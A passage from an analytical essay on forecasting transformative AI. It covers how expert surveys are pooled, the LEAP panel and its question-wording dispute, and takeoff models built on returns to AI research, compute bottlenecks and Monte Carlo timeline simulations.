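| All tasks, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The survey's published median for occupations is 2116, slightly later than in this reconstruction.)

The 80% point is as late as 2843 because a sizeable minority of the fitted curves still show low probabilities in 2500, which holds the average down. Most of the curves show near-certainty by then that machines could do every occupation, so the 80% point doesn't mean that AI researchers typically expect to wait eight centuries. Half of the respondents answered only about the next 50 years, so they gave no opinion on dates as late as 2843.

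The median doesn't depend on how far the minority is from everybody else. Suppose three experts put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%, and by 2100 at 10%, 95% and 99%. The average rises from 35% to 68%, and the median from 10% to 95%. For every milestone he plotted, Adamczewski found that the median starts below the average and later overtakes it, which gives a narrower distribution. He chose the median mostly for convenience and had very little confidence that it was better, even though this choice changed the results far more than the choice of curve did.

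The type of curve hardly changed the combined forecast, because most individual fits were acceptable and the spread came mainly from disagreement between respondents. Some fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the gamma fitted to those answers gave 99.98%. A forecaster working alone has no such disagreement to draw on, so the type of curve still matters. As found earlier, a gamma and a log-normal through the same two percentiles give very different chances of a wait beyond a century.

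Published charts of the survey can make researchers look more certain than they are. The shaded band in earlier charts shows the uncertainty in the survey's estimate of the average opinion, which is small because there were many respondents. Adamczewski's charts instead show the middle half of respondents, who put the chance of arrival by 2048 at anywhere from 1% to 60%. A band covering 95% of respondents would fill almost the whole chart.

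### Pooling two experts

With only two experts, the median and the average are the same, but an analyst still has to decide what to average. Suppose two experts give normal distributions for a milestone, with means of 2032 and 2044, each with a standard deviation of 6 years. Three common methods of combining them all give a median of 2038.

| Method | 80% interval | Width | Chance of arrival after the start of 2050 |
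|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two densities and rescale | 2033 to 2043 | 11 years | 0.2% |
| Average the two dates at each percentile | 2030 to 2046 | 15 years | 2% |
| Average the two probabilities for each date | 2027 to 2049 | 22 years | 8% |

Multiplying the densities treats the experts' evidence as independent, so combining two opinions gives a more precise forecast than either alone. Independence is hard to defend for AI, where everyone reads the same benchmark results. Averaging the dates makes sense if the experts share a model and each has guessed a little too early or too late, because the errors partly cancel. If the experts disagree about how AI works, and one of them is right but nobody can tell which, the analyst should average the probabilities.

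As with regimes, averaging probabilities adds the variance between the means to the variance within each distribution. Both are 6² = 36 here, so the total is 72, for a standard deviation of 8.5 years. Averaging the dates instead leaves out the variance between the means, which gives a standard deviation of 6 years.

Survey analysts often can't usefully average dates. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, a few respondents gave such enormous numbers that the mean wait for a 90% chance of automating all tasks was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years.

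Analysts can also average the logarithms of the odds, which gives more influence to extreme probabilities. For experts who give 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the log-odds method gives 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05%, but the log-odds result falls to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the expert has good reason to say 0.1%, but a serious fault if the expert is overconfident. The method also fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents to the AI Impacts survey did.

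### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Researchers can use the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to measure how much of the spread comes from disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. LEAP also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. It has sent participants a few questions roughly every month since June 2025, with prizes for accuracy on questions that can be scored. For quantities such as a benchmark score, respondents usually give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile.

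Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and split the variance as in the two-expert example. Across all the questions in the first three surveys that allowed this split, uncertainty within each expert's own forecast accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between experts for the other 51%. The pooled forecast's standard deviation is therefore about 1.4 times a typical expert's (√(1/0.49)).

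The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030. The middle half of experts gave medians from 9% to 30%, and the pooled distribution put half its probability between 7% and 35%. Within-person uncertainty made up 65% of the variance on this question for 2025 and 53% for 2030, so disagreement between experts mattered more for the later date. For the share of drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement mattered slightly less for 2040 than for 2030. A forecaster can't draw a general rule from these results to apply to a milestone in 2060.

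Experts' fields explain very little of the disagreement. When Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups of experts in pairs, only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups are small enough that the comparisons could miss modest differences, but they showed no sign that economists are generally sceptical or company staff generally optimistic.

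Pooling makes these experts' ranges only 1.4 times as wide, but they would need to be 2.7 times as wide if they were too narrow by the same factor as the finance chiefs'. After a full correction, within-person uncertainty would account for 88% of the variance. However, Murphy and colleagues, citing work by the statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting, note that averaging probabilities makes the result too wide if each expert is already well calibrated. An analyst who averages probabilities is in effect assuming that the individual experts are overconfident, and the finance evidence makes that assumption reasonable.

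Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's quartiles for the date were 2039, 2050 and 2065.

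The quartiles assume that AGI arrives by 2100. Multiplying their probabilities by the panel's 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is therefore about 2057 rather than 2050, and there is no unconditional 90th percentile before 2100. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to separate questions, and one person might have given a high chance of AGI but a late date.

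### When a vote share becomes a probability

The panel's 80% is a probability about what panelists will say. An earlier LEAP question with a similar design caused a dispute. In its first survey, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would, at that date, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

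Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a predicted vote share is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think that candidate is 90% likely to win. The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked through the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and persuaded the institute to correct its wording. At least one respondent said he had misread the question and given his own probability of rapid progress, so nobody knows how many answers are predicted vote shares.

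The distinction affects the spread as well as the average. Suppose an expert thinks 90% of panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% will choose it if it isn't.

| Expert's own chance of rapid progress | Expected share of panelists choosing "rapid" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 4% | 23% |
| 23% | 36% |
| 100% | 90% |

An answer of 23% would then mean the expert sees only a 4% chance of rapid progress. Two experts who are certain of opposite outcomes would differ by 70 points instead of 100, so the survey would understate their disagreement.

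The institute defended the question because it can eventually score the answers, even if people in 2030 still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It added that its main findings rest on other questions. Both points are fair, and titotal accepted the second. He suggested asking first for the expert's own probability and then for the panel's likely verdict, which would keep the scoring and remove the confusion. The 2026 AGI question is better because it asks for a true probability, but an expert who expects the panel to be slow to recognize AGI could still answer 80% while thinking AGI is more likely than that.

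Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious, because it included household robots making coffee as well as AI doing half of day-long programming jobs. AI's progress in software since then has weakened the complaint, but the general worry about anchoring remains, because respondents can infer from the lowest option on a list what the survey's designers regard as slow. Bouchard cites an extreme case of sensitivity to format from another of the institute's surveys. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. This is a reason to be particularly suspicious of a tail probability given in only one format.

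### Does disagreement require a broad forecast?

Averaging probabilities makes a forecast wide whenever experts disagree. Ord argues that this is how everyone should respond to disagreement about AI. His essay for Forethought gives two reasons, which one can set out as follows:

1. Intelligent, well-informed people have disagreed for years about when transformative AI will arrive, even though most of them have moved to earlier dates.
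2. No single person is in a good position to tell who is right. The experts draw on evidence and rules of thumb from different fields, and when equals disagree, the other person is right about half the time.
3. A forecaster should therefore give substantial weight to each of the main views.
4. Many of the experts have broad distributions of their own, so even someone who simply adopted one expert's view would usually end up with a broad forecast.
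5. Everyone should therefore have a broad distribution.

Steps 1 to 3 support the conclusion through disagreement between experts, and step 4 supports it separately through each expert's own uncertainty. For step 4, Ord cites timeline estimates that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

Ord doesn't say exactly how much expert disagreement should widen a forecast, but a simple calculation gives a minimum. He contrasts Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who was almost certain that extremely capable AI would arrive by 2030, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. A forecaster who gives Erdil's view a weight of w must put a probability of at least w/2 on arrival after 2045. With equal weights, that is at least 25%. With a weight of 20%, it is at least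 10%, so anyone whose 90th percentile is earlier than 2045 must give Erdil's view a weight of less than 20%.

#### Unequal expertise

Odds of 4 to 1 don't require much evidence. A forecaster who started with equal weights would reach them after observing two independent events, each twice as likely on Amodei's view as on Erdil's. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders came closer than superforecasters. This difference in track record is a good reason to reject equal weights, and Cooke's method would not assign them either.

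A forecaster should use track records on short-term forecasts to adjust the early percentiles more than to cut the late tail. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that the last few kinds of work will take decades to automate. That person and an optimist would make similar forecasts for this year, so scoring those forecasts can't show whose late tail is more accurate.

#### Different milestones and noisy answers

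Some of the disagreement comes from experts dating different events. Amodei and Erdil, for example, were describing different milestones, and pooling their dates directly would count that difference as uncertainty. The forecaster should first convert both dates to one milestone, adding an uncertain gap where necessary. This narrows the pooled spread but leaves real disagreement, such as the forty-year gap between the AI Futures Project's 90th percentiles for Automated Coder (AC).

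Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey probably have no settled opinion for it to measure, since changing "tasks" to "occupations" moves the median by more than 60 years. Adamczewski acknowledges this interpretation in a note, but Ord doesn't address it. Part of the difference between two respondents may then be noise that would change if they answered again next week. This noise is not evidence about when AI will arrive, so an analyst should average it out instead of adding it to the spread. The argument from disagreement is therefore stronger when it rests on people like Erdil and Kokotajlo, who have defended their views in detail for years, than when it rests on a 15-minute survey.

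#### Shared errors

Disagreement among experts reflects only the errors they don't share. Todd found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred, so a pool of their forecasts would also have been too slow, however widely they differed. In the two-expert example, the pooled standard deviation was 8.5 years. If both experts might also be wrong in the same direction, by an amount with a standard deviation of 6 years, the total becomes √(72 + 36) = 10.4 years. Adding more experts who read the same evidence would not reduce this shared error. The objection therefore strengthens Ord's conclusion, but it also means that a forecaster can't work out how broad to be from disagreement alone.

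#### Estimates that move together

Step 1 fails if experts come to agree, and there are some signs that their views are converging. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's and Erdil's distributions have moved closer together since 2023, with Kokotajlo's moving later and Erdil's earlier. The forecasting company FutureSearch tracked published AGI timelines from 2023 to April 2026. Several well-known forecasters moved to later dates during 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one.

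Forecasts can move in the same direction without converging. If medians of 2030 and 2045 each move two years earlier, they are still fifteen years apart. How close published dates look also depends on which forecasts one compares. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which charts forecasts at four points up to April 2026, warns that it counted quite different milestones as AGI. Forecasters who all change their minds in the same few months are probably reacting to the same few results, so their agreement adds less evidence than their number suggests. Even if they agreed completely on a median, step 4 would still apply, because people who agree on 2032 can all be very unsure of it.

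Step 4 has become weaker for the nearest milestones. Ord's main example was Kokotajlo's interval of more than 23 years for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), but by August his interval for AC was only about three years wide. A forecaster who follows Lifland and colleagues in expecting a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 will have a narrow distribution for that milestone, so Ord's argument about SAR has to rely on people outside that group.

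LEAP's median answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI, a similar milestone, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The LEAP survey closed six months before METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, so newer evidence may explain part of the gap. But when the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of its questions, about AI's impact on society by 2040, after nine eventful months, 74% of respondents changed their answers by at most one point on a ten-point scale. If the panel's AGI forecasts change as slowly, most of the gap will remain.

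## Takeoff speed and uncertain returns to research

A forecast of when AI will match human experts leaves open how fast AI will improve afterwards, which depends largely on a feedback loop. Once AI can do AI research, better software adds to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better software. But improvements get harder to find, so the loop may speed up or fade.

### The feedback equation

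Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, measured, for example, by how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute. E is the effective amount of research labour. λ measures how much progress speeds up when labour increases, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The equation leaves out limits on compute and data.

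Suppose AI does all the research, so that the effective number of researchers is proportional to A.

1. Replacing E with kA, where k is a constant, gives dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ.
2. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software, G = c × A^ε, where ε = λ − β.
3. The returns parameter is r = λ/β, so ε = β(r − 1). If r is above 1, growth speeds up as software improves. If r is exactly 1, growth is steady, and if r is below 1, it slows.
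4. Because G is proportional to A^ε, it grows at ε times the growth rate of A, so dG/dt = εG². This means that 1/G falls by ε every month. It starts at 1/g, where g is the current growth rate, so it reaches zero after T* = 1/(εg) months.

The equation has the same form as von Foerster's population curve, and the infinitely good software it gives at T* is likewise not a literal prediction. Chan and colleagues treat T* as the point where the model breaks down, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They add that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that such a curve can be accurate over a huge range of capability before it fails. T* is therefore best read as a measure of how sharply progress accelerates. The growth rate is twice its starting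 value halfway to T* and ten times that value at 90% of T*.

Chan and colleagues average central estimates from three fields of AI to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r = 1.386. Software improvements have recently doubled the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months, so g = ln 2/4.5 = 0.154 per month. T* is then 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 17 months. The table below varies r and holds β and g fixed. Its last column shows how long software takes to double ten times, a roughly thousandfold improvement, calculated as (1 − 2^(−10ε))/(εg).

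| r | Blow-up time T* | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.094 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.386 | 17 months | 16 months |
| 1.05 | 11 years | 38 months |
| 1.01 | 54 years | 43 months |
| 1 | never | 45 months |
| 0.727 | never | 11 years |

The blow-up time is extremely sensitive to r near the threshold, but the time needed for a fixed amount of progress is not. Lowering r from 1.05 to 1 moves T* from 11 years to never, but adds only seven months to the time ten doublings take. Whether there will be an explosion is therefore much more uncertain than how long a stated amount of progress will take.

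T* also depends on β, which published ranges for r leave out. The λ of 1.40 is odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Some researchers would probably duplicate each other's work, which would keep λ below 1. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.386, but T* would be 33 months.

Chan and colleagues also get about 17 months, but for the time until progress is ten times as fast. They assume that the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months. The table instead uses 4.5 months as the doubling time at the starting growth rate, so the first doubling takes slightly less. Under their assumption, T* would be 19 months.

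### A distribution for r

One published 90% interval for r runs from 0.727 to 2.094. Li and colleagues matched a log-normal to it, which puts 26% of the probability below 1, where the equation never blows up. In the other 74% of cases, the median blow-up time is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of it exceeding five years and a 7.4% chance of it exceeding ten.

Calculating T* again means dividing by an uncertain rate, because T* is 1/(εg) and ε can be close to zero. If r is above 1, the equation is certain to blow up, but the chance of waiting more than t months is about 8.7/t when t is large. The chance of waiting more than a century is therefore 0.7%, and the expected wait is infinite.

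Across all cases, the median blow-up time is about 27 months, the 70th percentile is nearly 13 years, and there is no 90th percentile. The time for ten doublings has a median of 22 months and a 90% interval of 6 months to 11 years. This takeoff forecast is still very wide, and all of its width comes from uncertainty about r.

### Chance and the size of improvements

Li and colleagues then asked how much luck adds. In their random-arrival model, each improvement multiplies A by the same factor, and the average arrival rate is proportional to A^ε. If every improvement doubles A and r is 1.386, each wait is on average 76% as long as the one before. The first wait averages 4.5 months, and the infinite series of waits totals 19 months on average.

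Chance alone gives a thin tail of slow takeoffs. A very slow takeoff mostly requires a very long wait for the first improvement, because later waits are shorter on average, and the probability of a long first wait falls exponentially with its length. With doubling-sized improvements and r known to be 1.386, the chance that the blow-up takes more than five years is about 1 in 7,000, compared with 15% when r is uncertain. Studying r would therefore improve a forecaster's estimate of the slow tail far more than modeling chance would.

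Luck matters more for the centre of the distribution, and how much it matters depends on the size of the improvements. Li and colleagues also calculated how soon a hypothetical observer could tell acceleration from steady progress. The observer sees every improvement arrive and knows the starting rate and how strong any acceleration would be. The observer makes one decision and accepts a 5% chance of error either way. The times below are averages, except for the ranges, and all assume r = 1.386.

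| Effect of each improvement on A | 90% range for the blow-up | Improvements the observer must see | Time to see them | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| Raises it by 10% | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubles it | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Multiplies it by ten | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

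If progress consists of many small steps, the blow-up date is predictable and observers have a long warning. If it consists of a few large steps, an observer becomes confident only when growth is already more than ten times as fast as at the start. Nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement in AI software. Real improvements also vary in size, which makes the date less predictable than it would be if the steps were equal and the average blow-up time were the same.

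Real observers would also need more data than the table suggests. Li and colleagues conjecture that not knowing the starting rate raises the number of improvements needed by about 60%. If observers also don't know how strong the acceleration is, no fixed number is enough, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks just like steady growth. Outsiders also see papers, model releases and benchmark scores rather than individual improvements.

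Relative uncertainty about the remaining time never shrinks in this model, because what remains after each improvement is a faster copy of the original process. With doubling-sized improvements, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current average doubling time, and there is a 5% chance that it is less than 2.1 times. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the blow-up must therefore start while the doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the example above, the doubling time is already 4.5 months on the first day of full automation, so the government would have to start before then. Preparations are easier to trigger correctly when tied to a doubling time than to a year, provided somebody is measuring it.

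### Where estimates of r come from

Before AI does all the research, one can estimate r by comparing how fast software quality and research input grow. If both grow steadily, r is the first rate divided by the second. For example, if software efficiency doubles twice while effective research labour doubles once, r is 2.

Computer chess has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, estimate how much each update improves its play and record how many tests they run. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses these records to estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the error is normally distributed, the chance that r exceeds 1 is about 13%. For four other kinds of software, including computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), the median estimates were above 1. But each of those estimates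 uses only one average growth rate for software efficiency, which Epoch AI compares to updating on "a single data point". For the US economy, r is only about 0.25 to 0.32, so high returns are not typical of research.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, produced the estimates that Chan and colleagues use. They used the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models as a proxy for research labour. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, and the widest of the three intervals is 0.38 to 2.71.

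Several known errors affect these numbers, and they do not all push the same way:

- **Borrowed ideas.** Language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Counting only language papers misses that work. If the missing research grew more slowly than the research in the count, the true r is higher.
- **Growing compute.** Software and compute improved together, and some software ideas, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, give large gains only at large scale. With compute held fixed, r would be lower.
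- **Missing kinds of progress.** Most estimates measure the efficiency of a model's main training run and ignore later training and better tools. Including them would raise r.
- **Steady growth.** The calculation assumes that software has improved at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for this is weak and that reasoning models may have sped progress up.

Researchers also measure something different from what the equation requires. Halving the compute needed to run an AI doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. Halving the compute needed to train one lets the company train a more capable AI, and it isn't clear how many extra researchers that is worth. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would add little to AI research, while one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in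 the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the two effects separate parameters. One is how much the research an AI does per unit of compute increases as technology improves, and the other is how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. This split is sensible, but it adds a second parameter that forecasters have little data to estimate.

### Simulating the whole takeoff

The equation starts from today's growth rate, which probably makes takeoff look too slow. If a company suddenly gained millions of AI researchers, software progress would jump at once, whatever r is. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, included this jump in a simulation. They kept compute fixed, let r decline as software neared its limits, and drew three inputs at random from log-uniform ranges, which give equal probability to equal ratios:

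| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Speed of software progress just after full automation, relative to recent years | 2 to 32 times |
| r at that point | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Remaining room for software to improve | 6 to 16 factors of ten |

They estimate about a 60% chance that the loop compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means the combined progress from compute and software in a recent year.

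Their range for r puts 58% of the probability above 1, but the 60% figure also depends on the size of the jump and how soon software reaches its limits. If the jump is eightfold, the middle of the first range, and r is exactly 1, one year brings eight years' worth of software progress. If software accounts for half of all AI progress, that is four years of AI progress with no acceleration after the jump. Conversely, a high r may not be enough if the jump is small or software soon reaches its limits. The jump also divides T* by the same factor, so an eightfold jump would reduce the 17-month example to about two months.

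The third range relies most heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden based it on interviews in which people guessed how far AI could exceed the efficiency of the human brain. In reply to a critic, one of them agreed that the real uncertainty is far wider than the simulated range, and that very dramatic explosions should have more probability than they do in the simulation. More room for improvement can't slow takeoff, so extending this range upwards would fatten the fast tail but hardly change the chance of a slow takeoff, which depends on the other two inputs.

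### Compute as a bottleneck

The most serious objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI labour cannot replace it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists four inputs that could hold the loop back: human labour for tasks AI cannot do, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, and compute for training.

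The simplest way to include experimental compute is to make research input a product, labour^(1−s) × compute^s. If compute is fixed, only labour grows, so the loop accelerates only if (1 − s) × r exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate s at about two-thirds from the share of research spending that goes on compute. This value divides every estimate of r by three, which puts all the central estimates below 1. Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli used to analyse Anthropic's acceleration, sets s at 0.45. The table applies both values of s to log-normal distributions matched to two of the published intervals.

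| Weight on compute, s | Chance of acceleration, interval 0.73 to 2.09 | Chance of acceleration, language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 97% |
| 0.45 | 11% | 52% |
| 0.67 | 0.3% | 7% |

The choice of s changes the answer far more than the choice between the two intervals, yet the published ranges for r do not account for it. A forecaster who draws r from one of those ranges and leaves out compute will be much too confident that progress accelerates. The two-thirds figure for s is a spending share, which equals s only if markets are competitive and describes today's mix of people and machines, so a forecaster who settles on it will be much too confident that progress does not accelerate.

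Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025 instead of from counts of papers. On a natural-log scale, they put yearly growth at 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. Weighting compute by two-thirds and staff by one-third gives input growth of about 1.15, so r is about 0.96 even before the adjustment for fixed compute. This estimate leaves out all the research that OpenAI borrowed from elsewhere.

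A product formula may still overstate labour's contribution, because it lets enough extra researchers make up for any shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one input replaces the other. Their baseline model found that labour and compute are good substitutes. When they allowed for experiments that must grow along with the largest training runs, they found almost no substitution. In that case compute limits the pace of progress, and r hardly matters. The same limited data support both results, so forecasters should give weight to each.

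Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* supports the pessimistic version. He reports that the algorithms that most improve capability at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. More efficient software doesn't necessarily help. If it reduces the compute needed for experiments and frontier training by the same proportion, companies will train larger models and need larger experiments to match.

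There are two good replies to the argument that limited compute would prevent a software intelligence explosion. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and millions of AI researchers might get better at it. A bottleneck may also set in only after a large acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which labour and compute are moderately poor substitutes (ρ = −0.2, where ρ = 0 is the product formula and lower values mean poorer substitution). With equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited labour would speed up research by a factor of 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 32. Progress could not accelerate without limit, but at that pace a doubling that now takes 4.5 months would take about four days. At ρ = −1, the same calculation gives a factor of only 2. Epoch AI, which the essay quotes, knew of no good estimate of how strongly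 the inputs depend on each other.

Compute bottlenecks are therefore more certain to prevent the blow-up than to prevent a fast takeoff. If the milestone is ten doublings away, a 32-fold limit may never matter, but a twofold limit would make the ten doublings take at least 22 months, even if labour became unlimited on the first day.

Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. AI can generate its own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, coding and much of AI research. In biology, checking an answer may take a laboratory and several months, which supports the view that there will be a long gap between a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

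### Training time and other delays

Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, and an improvement adds nothing to the AI workforce until a model that uses it is running. Li and colleagues model this delay by making research labour depend on the quality of software a fixed time earlier. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents the blow-up for every value of r.

Even with the delay, takeoff is still explosive for a forecaster interested in any finite level of capability. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Once software is a thousand times better than at the start, it takes roughly another 6.4 months to become a million times better, and 6.4 more to become a trillion times better.

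Ord proves a more general result for loops that run in separate rounds, each producing a better AI. To reach infinity in a finite time, the loop must complete infinitely many rounds in that time, so the rounds must shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. If the first round takes one year and each later round takes half as long as the last, all the rounds fit into two years. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, so the loop can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement per round.

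In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) respond to the objection about training time by arguing that more efficient algorithms can shorten training runs and experiments as well as improve their results. Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run. This answers the claim that three months is a fixed minimum, but Ord is probably right that rounds will stop shrinking well above zero. The minimum length matters most for the fast tail. If a round takes at least a month and the milestone needs six rounds, takeoff takes at least six months, and any simulation that reaches the milestone in three weeks is wrong.

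### Could experiments narrow the range?

Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical analysis of existing data will add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. One experiment would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how many useful algorithms they find. Another would test how often ideas that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Both would provide direct evidence on s and on how well labour can replace compute, where current estimates vary most.

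A reader doubted that such experiments would reveal much beyond what ordinary machine-learning research already covers, and preferred to study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data. That would help predict when full automation will arrive, but not how the pace of research would change afterwards. A more serious difficulty with the experiments is practical. As Ho and Whitfill admit, testing whether an idea works at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and very few organisations have that much.

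## Models with many uncertain parameters, and the chance that the model is wrong

Davidson and Houlden simulated takeoff by drawing three inputs at random. Most detailed timeline models use the same technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, with many more inputs:

1. Write equations that turn the inputs, such as a doubling time, into an arrival date.
2. Give each input a probability distribution instead of a single value.
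3. Draw one value for every input and calculate the date.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The share of runs that reach the milestone by 2030 is the model's probability of arrival by 2030.

More runs reduce the sampling noise in the result, but they add no information about the inputs.

### Correlation and the width of the result

In step 3, the forecaster has to decide whether the inputs vary together. Suppose a milestone needs six steps in sequence, and each takes six months on average with a standard deviation of three months. If the total is roughly normal, these are the results:

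| Correlation between any two steps | Standard deviation of the total | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 27 to 45 months |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 16 to 56 months |
| 1 | 18 months | 13 to 59 months |

Slow steps offset quick ones only if they are slow for unrelated reasons. A shortage of training data could delay all six steps, and allowing for such shared delays widens the forecast. Correlation can also narrow a forecast. If a model divides a distance by a speed, its forecast is narrower when longer distances tend to go with faster progress.

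Assuming independence also makes a forecast narrower whenever the forecaster splits it into more steps, even if they have learned nothing new about the milestone. Treating the 36 months as a single step with a standard deviation of 18 months gives the last row of the table. Splitting them into six independent steps, each with a standard deviation of half its length, gives the first row, and splitting them into 36 such steps gives a range of 32 to 40 months.

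Every run also uses the same equations. The simulation shows how the date varies with the inputs if those equations are right. It leaves out the chance that they are wrong unless the forecaster includes rival equations and gives each a weight.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, written for Open Philanthropy, established this style of AI forecasting. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She used six estimates, each anchored to a fact about biology, and gave each a wide distribution and a weight.

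Three of the anchors, which together received 65% of the weight, assumed a neural network that needs about as much computing power to run as a human brain. They differed in how long the AI must work on a task before it learns whether it did well. The other three used the computation a brain performs while growing up (5%), the size of the human genome (10%) and all the computation in animal brains during evolution (10%). Cotra left the last 10% unassigned. She then projected how much computation a developer could afford each year, and her median forecast was about 2050.

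A brain performs roughly 10^24 operations while growing up, and evolution used roughly 10^41, so these two anchors are 17 factors of ten apart. The dates they imply are 34 years apart if affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold every two years, and 17 years apart if it grows tenfold every year. Faster growth therefore makes the forecast both earlier and narrower, even if nobody learns which anchor is right.

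The weighted mixture accounts for some of the model uncertainty, because the anchors are different theories of what training requires. But it covers only the theories Cotra thought of, and all six assume that AI arrives when there is enough computation.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025) presented the model behind *AI 2027*. The model estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, with 30 copies running for every human research engineer.

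The simpler of its two versions extends METR's time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Most of the inputs are log-normal distributions, each set by an 80% interval. These were Lifland's:

| Input | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start, at 80% success | 15 minutes | none (fixed) |
| Time horizon required | 10 work-years | 1 work-month to 1,200 work-years |
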